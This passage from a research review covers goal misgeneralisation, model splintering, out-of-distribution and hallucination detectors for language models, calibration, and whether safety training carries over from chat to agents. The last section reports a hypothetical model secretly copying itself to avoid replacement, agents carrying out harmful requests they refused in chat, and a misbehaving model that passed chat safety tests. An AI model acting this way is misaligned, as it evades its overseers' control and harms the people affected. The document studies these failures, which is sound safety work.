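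The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It predicted preferences well using 57 settings shared across 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had only a modest effect overall. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

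### Model splintering

Predictions of this kind come from outside the system. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has proposed that the system itself should look for the point at which rules that fit its training start to produce different results. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls this model splintering, which happens when the concepts used to define a goal break down as the model of the world changes.

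His post *technical model refinement formalism* represents a model as

M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features, E is the set of environments that the model covers, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law. A refinement, M*, covers at least the same environments better, for example more accurately. One refinement of the ideal gas model adds the size of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. A map, q, takes each environment in the refined model to its counterpart in the old one.

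Now suppose the old model came with a reward, R. A refactoring of R is a reward on the refined model that agrees with it wherever the two models correspond:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

There are usually many refactorings, and Armstrong calls one natural if it is simple in terms of the new features. If there is no single natural refactoring, the refinement has splintered the reward. In practice, splintering is a matter of degree, because two refactorings may differ only slightly or only in rare environments.

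Armstrong's main example comes from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are blue, furred, glowing eggs. A person trains a system to count rubes and thinks only about colour, but the system registers all four features. In training, it could count red objects, smooth objects or cubes and always get the same total. It could even use a formula that adds 1 for a cube, ½ for smoothness and ½ for not glowing, then subtracts 1 for redness. The table shows what happens when the features no longer occur together.

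| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The system can calculate this disagreement without determining which rule is right, so the disagreement can signal that the system has left its training distribution. The rules can also disagree over features that nobody considered at first. Suppose the system later learns that all the rubes in training contained palladium and all the bleggs contained vanadium. If it then encounters many rubes that contain vanadium, "count red objects" and "count objects with palladium" are both simple extensions of its original task but give different counts.

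This signal ignores changes that don't matter to the goal, unlike a novelty score. A car in a colour that nobody has used before is new, but every sensible rule still classifies it as a car. The signal resembles the disagreement region in testable learning, which is the set of inputs on which the plausible rules differ. Testable learning fixes the set of rules in advance, while Armstrong's version lets new features add candidate rules.

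The system has to compare its current model with the original training environment. Suppose it first extends "count red objects" to the whole factory while its model includes only colour, then adds shape later. Each step has one obvious continuation, so the system never notices the ambiguity. Comparing the final model directly with the training data would show that "count cubes" fitted the data equally well.

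### Grue and other objections

All of this depends on which rules count as natural. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Rewards have the same problem. A rule that counts every red object except the next one fits the rube factory's training data perfectly. If such rules were allowed, the reward would splinter even when the next object was an exact copy of one from training.

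Simplicity rules out "grue" only relative to a choice of basic terms. If "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", were the basic terms, "green" would be the word that needed a date in its definition. Measures of distance also depend on how things are described, as earlier sections showed. Armstrong's formalism does not define "natural" or "simple".

Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, illustrated the difficulty to Armstrong with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. It grows almost every day, so the world is always in a new state. The past behaviour of someone who seems to want a high bank balance is also consistent with wanting a low one once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly in this sense. He proposed ignoring sudden reversals when nothing relevant has changed, unless the person's behaviour hints at one. He conceded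 that human judgement currently decides what is relevant. This approach is reasonable, but a system needs some of that judgement before it can use the signal.

Preferring natural rules can also mislead a system. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal pointed out that the factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave them there, but a system that prefers simple rules would discard a rule like "all rubes except that one". In CoinRun, "go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin", so the system has to keep several simple rules, not just the simplest.

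Another commenter objected that refining a model and moving out of distribution are separate events. The commenter's example was a classifier that learns from black cats and white dogs and then meets a white cat. It is now out of distribution, but its model hasn't changed. Most neural networks have a fixed architecture and never acquire new features in Armstrong's sense. Armstrong replied that the same remedies might work in both situations. The commenter agreed that this was often true once trouble had started, but not for prevention. To prevent trouble from moving out of distribution, developers should watch the inputs, and to prevent trouble from model refinement, they should control how the system updates itself. The objection seems right, but the rules "black means cat" and "cat-shaped means cat" still give different answers for the white cat. Only a system that has kept both rules can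 detect this.

### Training predictors to disagree

An ordinary classifier keeps just one rule. Armstrong's remedy, concept extrapolation, is to generate several rules that fit the old data, then choose between them or act in a way that satisfies them all. In CoinRun, for example, an agent could pick up the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

Separately trained copies of a network, as in an ordinary ensemble, may all learn the same rule. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour in agents trained from different random starting points.

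*Diversify and Disambiguate*, a method that Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn published in 2022, therefore trains classifiers to differ. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and there are also unlabelled pictures from the new context. Each classifier has to fit the labelled pictures, and the training loss has a second term:

loss = errors on labelled pictures + λ × mutual information on unlabelled pictures.

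Mutual information measures how much one classifier's answer reveals about the other's. If the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, two classifiers that both use the background always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. If one uses the animal and the other the background, it is zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because it would favour a second classifier that reverses the first one's answers on the new pictures. Reversed answers still have a mutual information of 1 bit, so this loss, which penalises mutual information, does not reward them. Another term in the loss stops a classifier from giving the same answer to every picture, which would also reduce mutual information to zero.

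A person can then show which rule was intended by labelling a few of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn report that the method finds classifiers that rely on robust features in both image and language tasks.

The unlabelled data must include cases where the candidate rules disagree. If the new pictures also show only cows on grass and camels on sand, they contain no evidence that animal and background are different features. A few such cases may not be enough. If 90% of the new cows stand on grass and 90% of the new camels on sand, classifiers for animal and background still have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, so the loss penalises the pair that a developer would want.

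Armstrong says one of the main lessons of his practical work is that unlabelled data can show which distinctions between features are useful. In one example, each training picture stacks two handwritten zeros, labelled "zero", or two handwritten ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve and stroke is also a feature that could distinguish the two classes, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If the unlabelled pictures often show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between left and right.

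Aligned AI applied its method to an old story about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognise the weather. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but failed on new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their algorithm produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels, along with the pictures on which the two disagreed most. Two of these pictures were enough for a person to see that one classifier used brightness and the other used tanks. The second classifier sorted the new pictures correctly. This shows that the idea can work, but not how often, because Leask and colleagues published neither accuracy figures nor the details of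 the algorithm with the demonstration.

Asking a person is easy when the system can show two pictures. Another commenter on this work observed that asking is much harder when the rules differ over an abstract concept that exists only in the system's internal numbers.

Armstrong suggests that a system with nobody to ask should maximise a conservative mixture of the candidate rewards, such as the sum of their logarithms. Suppose a system has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether the goal is happy people or videos of them. With 100 units of effort, an even split scores ln 50 + ln 50 ≈ 7.8, while putting 99 into videos and 1 into people scores about 4.6, so the system produces a good deal of both. The method fails when the candidates are exact opposites, as with the bank balance, because anything that helps one harms the other.

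### Can the CoinRun agent tell when to ask for help?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether existing detectors could give a CoinRun agent a useful warning. They trained the agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. At each step, a detector decided whether the agent would take its own action or ask the expert for one. Trinh and colleagues compared how often the agent reached the coin with each detector when it asked for help equally often, without setting a penalty for using the expert's time.

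Five detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They measured the probability and logit of the most likely action, the probability and logit of the action it took, and the entropy of all the probabilities. Their thresholds came from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its top probability was among the lowest 20% of the values recorded in training, which would make it ask about 20% of the time there. On the new levels it also asked about 20% of the time, which suggests that its uncertainty had hardly changed.

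The agent did better with each of the five detectors than it did without help, and no detector was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unusual observations with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. The method was barely better than the uncertainty detectors when given the raw game images, where a coin covers few pixels and the background and scenery vary much more. It was clearly better when given the agent's internal features.

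Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with the same fixed probability at every step. It did significantly better than an agent using the uncertainty detectors, and about as well as one using Deep SVDD. They suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin. Without this comparison, the improvement over playing alone would have looked like evidence that the detectors worked. Even with the best detector, the agent asked for help at times that had no apparent connection with the coin.

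Two policies for asking for help were trained directly on the new levels to find out how much better a detector could be. One received the raw images and the other received the agent's internal features. A real developer couldn't train on the new levels, so the results are only a benchmark. The table shows how often each policy asked for help.

| Input to the policy | Coin present | No coin present |
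|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies led to the coin far more often than any of the detectors, and more often than the expert playing alone. The policy with raw images used the coin as its cue to request help. The other requested help near ledges, where the new levels often placed coins and where the expert's next jump mattered most. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, because "go right" never required it. This would be another case of features that omit what the training task didn't need.

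The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because a policy that can succeed by watching for ledges has little reason to use the coin even if the features contain it. A classifier trained to find the coin from the agent's features would be a better test. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed randomly placed coins less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin had some effect on those agents' behaviour. Either way, the coin's new position didn't stand out enough in the features for an ordinary detector to use it.

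CoinRun is one game, but a broader comparison also found no reliable way to decide when an agent should ask an expert for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the test conditions. To choose settings without such access, Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation on the training tasks, using a deliberately weakened copy of the agent as the novice and the normal agent as the expert. This worked well for selecting among the available policies, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of those policies.

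Benjamin Plaut, who supervised the CoinRun study, has since reported that asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it worked better than sophisticated OOD detectors in CoinRun and a similar maze game. This simple rule measures lack of progress, so it doesn't need to represent the coin or recognise anything new. It suits games in which running past the coin only wastes time, but the request for help would come too late for an agent whose wrong goal leads to irreversible damage.

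## What counts as unfamiliar to a language model?

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is first pretrained on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and answer questions. This makes it hard to say which inputs are out of distribution (OOD). In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out that companies often keep their training data secret, and that even the available data are too vast for computing the statistics many detectors need, such as the average of the features. A language model also has no fixed list of classes. A classifier of cats and dogs has no right answer for an aeroplane, but a language model can put almost any answer into words.

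The two stages of training also provide two reference points. If all the instructions in the later training were in English, an instruction in Icelandic is new relative to that stage, even if the model read a lot of Icelandic in pretraining. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity among the obstacles to using OOD detectors with large language models. People who deploy a model often use a third reference point, the texts they expect it to receive. A bank may want its assistant to flag requests for recipes, although the model has seen many recipes. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines novelty as difference from the texts expected in use rather than absence from pretraining.

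An input can also be new in one respect and familiar in all others. Suppose a model has learned to summarise short news articles.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | An article about an enzyme discovered last week |
| Wording | An ordinary article full of typing errors |
| Format | The same facts in a table |
| Length | A 300-page report |
| Task | A request to write the article that fits a given summary |

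A change as small as a different publisher can matter. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to summarise BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", even though the language, the task and most of the topics were familiar.

### Perplexity

The usual stand-in for distance from the training data is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model itself. For a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N, it is

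PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose the text is "The cat purred" and the three tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. If the text is "The cat evaporated" and the last token gets a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20.

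Pretraining raises the probability of the training text, so a text with high perplexity is probably unlike most of what the model was trained on. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate perplexity without seeing the training data. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a local surprise. Adding one token with a probability of 0.001 to 29 tokens with a perplexity of 4 raises the perplexity only to about 4.8. Perplexity is also a density score, so it has the same weakness that density models showed with simple images, and a repetitive text can get a low perplexity however strange it is.

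### Familiar facts in unfamiliar words

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to study what happens inside a model when a statement keeps its meaning but its wording becomes less familiar. Earlier researchers had found that a small classifier, called a probe, could often tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. Haller and colleagues trained such probes on ten models from four families. They also tried P(True), a method that prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

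They then altered the statements with software. Some versions contained one to five typing errors, and others had a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters. Another version imitated the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). The researchers also negated statements, which swaps true and false, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version. Otherwise, a probe trained on clean text might fail on typing errors simply because its training data contained none.

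To check whether perplexity reflects the training data, Haller and colleagues used OLMo, a family of models whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred in those data. Across the original and altered versions of one dataset, the logarithm of the average count correlated with perplexity at −0.69. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to the counts, but it leaves about half of their variation unexplained. Using the counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusion about the probes.

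For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods separated true from false on the original simple statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as perplexity rose, about four times as steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The decline was similar when Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a correct answer on a benchmark is not evidence that the underlying representation will survive rewording.

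The pattern had exceptions. Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, showed almost no decline, while Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, had the steepest decline with the activation probes. Translation damaged the probes more than the other alterations did, but barely changed perplexity. Topics with low perplexity weren't consistently more robust. Sociology was robust and high-school world history was not, which suggests that more text on a topic may not be enough to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

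The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Haller and colleagues' conclusion that the models' knowledge itself is brittle. Their activation probes read only the last token of each statement, and information about truth could remain elsewhere in the network after a stray comma has disturbed the activations there. P(True) doesn't have this limitation and also declined, but it depends partly on how well the model handles the question about the statement.

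### Unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can be sure that a test question is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. They wanted to know when chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works on unfamiliar problems.

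Each problem starts with a short string of letters and applies two operations in turn. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. Because the researchers knew the training data, they could change the task, the length or the format while holding the rest fixed.

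The models got every problem completely right when the test used the same combinations of operations as training. They got 0.01% right when both operations were familiar but their combination was new, and none right when an operation was absent from training.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters then letters; both mixed orders | Position then position | 100% | 0.01% |
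| One mixed order | The other mixed order | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the models wrote a correct intermediate step and then finished as if the problem were one of the familiar combinations. Their rare successes were accidents, on strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA, so the wrong operation gives the right answer. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which is roughly the success rate. In the second row, the models applied the operations in the order they had learned, and the answer was right only because order does not affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation for which order does matter, the models' answers were wrong as well.

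Length had an equally sharp effect. Models trained on strings of four letters got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Changes to the question's format also reduced accuracy, which fell steadily as more tokens were inserted, deleted or replaced. Insertions usually did the most damage. Models with up to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way as tiny ones. But a model learned the new combination quickly when it made up only around 15 in every 100,000 examples.

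Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that performance depends on the distance between training and test data, and they prove a bound on the loss that uses total variation distance. The bound explains little here because a three-letter string is never the same as a four-letter string. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, and the bound then allows any loss. They calculate their separate measure of distance in length from the increase in error, so it can't also explain that increase. The experiments show abrupt failure outside the training data more clearly than they show a law relating failure to distance.

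The main objection is that results from small models trained on uniform data may reveal little about large models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task leaves out the richness and ambiguity of natural language. A model trained only on four-letter strings gets no evidence that length can vary, whereas pretraining data contains texts of every length and a huge variety of combined tasks. One of their own results supports the objection, since their models handled new lengths better when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the models to a range of lengths. Frontier models also do things that are hard to explain as copying the nearest training example. According to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), they now solve, with some regularity, problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

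Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and found similar failures. With 30% of the tokens changed, accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. But these models had learned the letter task through further training on the same narrow data. So broad pretraining doesn't necessarily make a skill robust when a model learns it later from uniform examples. The result doesn't show that skills learned from varied text are equally fragile.

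### Detectors for text

Many image detectors represent each image with one list of features. A language model produces a list for every token, and the simplest way to score a text is to average these lists and measure the Mahalanobis distance from the average to the training texts. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose each familiar text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each new text has two tokens, with features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No token in the new texts resembles a familiar one, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

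Their method, AP-OOD, learns several directions in feature space. For each direction w, it gives a token with features z a weight proportional to

e^(β w·z),

so tokens that point in that direction count for more, and β sets how much more. It then compares the weighted average with the same quantity for the training texts and adds up the squared differences over all directions. If β is zero, every token counts equally, and the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

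On a model trained to summarise BBC news, AP-OOD detected an average of 95% of new texts at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 72% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from the hardest case, articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where recall rose from 26% to 87%. Every method that scored input features flagged nearly all casual dialogues as new, but perplexity and entropy, which use the model's output probabilities, missed about half of them. On a translation model, recall rose only from 23% to 30%. Some of the collections treated as new in that test were news texts and discussions of news, which may not have differed much from the training data.

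The perplexity of the model's output also gave mixed results. In summarisation its AUROC for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 0.42, worse than guessing, but in translation only AP-OOD detected more new texts. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of acceptable outputs. A sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity suggests that the sentence is unfamiliar. An article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when the article is entirely familiar.

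Saghir's experiments show two ways a novelty detector for text can mislead. He used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and described each text by how the model's activations change from one layer to the next. A text's novelty score was its distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 ordinary texts. He also adapted scores from earlier work, including D²HScore, and compared the results before and after matching the ordinary and unusual texts for length.

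| Texts to flag | D²HScore, all lengths | D²HScore, matched lengths | Saghir's distance, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Attempts to get round a model's safety training | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Toxic conversations | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The figures are AUROCs. The high scores in the first column came largely from differences in length between the unusual and ordinary texts. With lengths matched, Saghir's own score still separated the first two kinds of unusual text from ordinary text, but it ranked the other two as more ordinary than the ordinary texts. The features still held some useful information, since a simple classifier trained on them with labels reached 0.64 on fresh examples of hate speech, compared with 0.44 for the distance score.

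The reversal occurs because a group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance around that centre. Suppose the reference is at 0 and ordinary texts are centred there with a standard deviation of 1, so their average squared distance is 1. If hate speech has its centre at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so it is closer on average even though its centre is further away. The image models that rated narrowly distributed pictures as more familiar failed for much the same reason.

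Flipping the score wouldn't help, because it would then fail on spam. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.55 for hate speech but fell from 0.74 to 0.64 for spam. This adjustment also requires knowing in advance which group each text belongs to. The reversal appeared again in a new collection of toxic comments and in ironic tweets, but not clearly in ten other comparisons. A user therefore can't assume that a distance score points in the right direction without testing it on labelled examples.

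Detectors of this kind have trouble with fine distinctions too. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to detect whether a request falls within the job a company has given a model. They broke the activations at each layer into thousands of more interpretable features and recorded which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer. In an initial test, checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.84 for checking each layer's features alone. But performance dropped sharply for a 2-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 150 narrowly defined requests. They think many of these requests activate the same features, which would make them hard for the detector to tell apart.

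### Detecting wrong answers instead

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use ideas from OOD detection for a different purpose, to catch hallucinations, which they define simply as incorrect responses. They treat each new token as a classification in which the classes are the entire vocabulary. The model gives every token a logit, calculated from the current features and a list of weights for that token. The distance from the features to the point at which another token would win is approximately

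(logit of the chosen token − logit of the other) / (distance between their weights).

If the logits differ by 3 and the weights are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. If the weights are 6 apart, the distance is only 0.5, so a smaller change in the features would change the choice. The detector adjusts this distance for how far the features lie from their typical value, then averages it over the leading alternatives and then over all the tokens in the answer. A low average suggests that the answer is wrong.

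Nobody can average the features over all the training data, so the method instead uses the point where the model's preferences between tokens are as even as possible. For Llama 3.2 3B, this is the zero point. On common-sense questions, a related score worked better with this point (AUROC 0.66) than with an average taken from sample questions (0.63).

Across three reasoning tests and two models, the boundary method had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, against 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. It needs only one answer, and it did better than methods that compare several answers to the same question. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are a few tokens long and there is little to average. On questions that people often answer with a common misconception, the method's AUROC was 0.68. Such questions are hard for any score based on uncertainty,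 because a popular error can be very familiar to the model.

### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

If a model could accurately estimate how likely it was to be right, many of these detectors would be unnecessary. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained models are well calibrated on questions with a fixed set of answers, meaning their probabilities match how often they are right. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 models fine-tuned for chat. Most gave their answers probabilities above 95% even when right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated.

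This can make a model answer when it shouldn't. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that acts on its 95% confidence will answer, but if it is right 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.2 points per question.

Probabilities that are too high can still rank answers usefully, just as they could help separate new images from familiar ones. In an earlier version of the study with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues found that the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Declining doubtful questions, using a threshold chosen with just 20 labelled questions, substantially improved the models'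 scores.

Plaut and colleagues didn't test the pretrained versions, because many of them didn't reliably answer in the required format. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later supported the contrast between pretrained and chat models. It measures confidence by sampling answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Pretrained models were calibrated in this sense across a range of question-answering tasks, and training them to follow instructions systematically broke the calibration.

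The paper's explanation is that pretraining penalises a model for probabilities it could easily have corrected. This works only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Chain-of-thought reasoning breaks calibration because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet produced. *BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues, uses the difference between the pretrained and chat models to improve calibration. It gives the chat model's answer to the pretrained version and uses that version's probabilities as the confidence.

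For the newest models, researchers often have to rely on the confidence a model states in words. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier models and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random between four options and always stated 25% would score 0.19 on average, while one that was right 70% of the time and always stated 100% would score 0.30. Several of the models had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly states its chance of being right.

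The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, and two models scored better than the human tester. So good calibration is possible after later training, but a user can't infer it from a model's accuracy or release date.

All of these tests use questions with known answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* finds that researchers have not adequately studied calibration on open conjectures in mathematics. Nobody can fully score a model's confidence about such a conjecture until someone finds a proof or a counterexample.

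## Does safe behaviour carry over to new contexts, and can monitors tell when it fails?

Developers train language models to be safe as well as accurate, for example to refuse to help with a crime or to admit that an action failed. This safety training uses examples from particular contexts, and people then use the model in others. The largest recent change of context has been from chat to agents. A chat model only answers messages, whereas an agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it information, carries out the actions it chooses (such as running code or sending an email) and reports the results.

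### From chat to agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that such tests rely on two assumptions. The first, scaffold generalisation, is that a model's answers predict what it will do inside a scaffold. The second, situation generalisation, is that its behaviour in some real situations predicts its behaviour in others. Most safety training relies on the same assumptions, because it rewards the better of two written answers to a short prompt.

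In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a test tells a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, mentions that the model can access the company's files, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent in that position might receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about research papers and a cheerful email about a software update. It would have to work out for itself that the update meant its replacement, and nobody would list its options. They group the differences between the test and the real situation under four headings.

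| | Question in a test | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that highlights the moral issue | A long stream of mixed information |
| Outputs | Often a choice between a few listed answers | Any sequence of actions that the tools allow |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Many steps, with feedback after each |
| Internal processing | No memory of earlier sessions | Stored memories, and prompts that encourage planning |

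Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that these differences matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to misbehave and gave it standard training on human preferences. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say the general size of the gap is still unclear. Training inside a scaffold should help, but customers build their own scaffolds, so a developer can't train on all of them.

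### Is safety harder to generalise than skill?

Safe behaviour may fail to carry over for reasons other than poor training. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the safe way to do a task depends on the details of the task in a more complicated way than the simplest way to get it done. For example, a drone may have to fly to a target behind a no-fly zone. If the target moves a metre to the left, the direct route hardly changes, but the shortest safe route may switch from one side of the zone to the other. The safe routes will therefore be harder than the direct ones for a learner to predict if it has seen only some of the targets.

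They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a controller steers a system towards a goal and the task determines how much each kind of deviation costs. Here "safe" means performing as well as possible under the worst disturbances. The Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the most that the best controller can change per unit of change in the task. Under several technical conditions,

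Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [a (2 + 4b²r)] × Lip(unsafe),

where a measures how much of the system's state persists from one step to the next, b how strongly actions affect it, and r how cheap actions are. The factor α, which is at most 1, is highest when one part of the system has the extreme values of all three. If α, b and r are all 1, the multiplier is 1/(6a). With a = 0.02, the safe controller is at least eight times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. With a = 0.2 the multiplier is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive at all. In simulations, however, it was consistently more sensitive, even when the conditions of the theorem did not hold.

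Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a neural network flew a simulated quadcopter. In another, a small language model learned to handle customer records in a simulated web browser by imitating a much larger model. The safe teacher in the browser experiment would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The table shows how far the agents' actions were from their teachers', on a scale that differs between settings.

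| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids risky regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Prepares for disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The agents imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe ones much less accurately. These errors measure departures from the teacher rather than accidents, and an agent can depart from a safe teacher without doing harm. Imitation is only one way to train an agent. Still, the language model's results suggest that good safety scores on familiar tasks can hide a problem that ordinary performance on new tasks wouldn't reveal.

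### Safety training that carried over

Other experiments have had much better results, including with training that used no agents. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) started with a written specification of how a model should behave and had the model, Qwen 3.6-27B, create its own training data. The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action, along with criteria for judging the answers. The researchers then sampled 16 answers to each dilemma and trained the model on the one it judged best. Each training example was a single question and answer.

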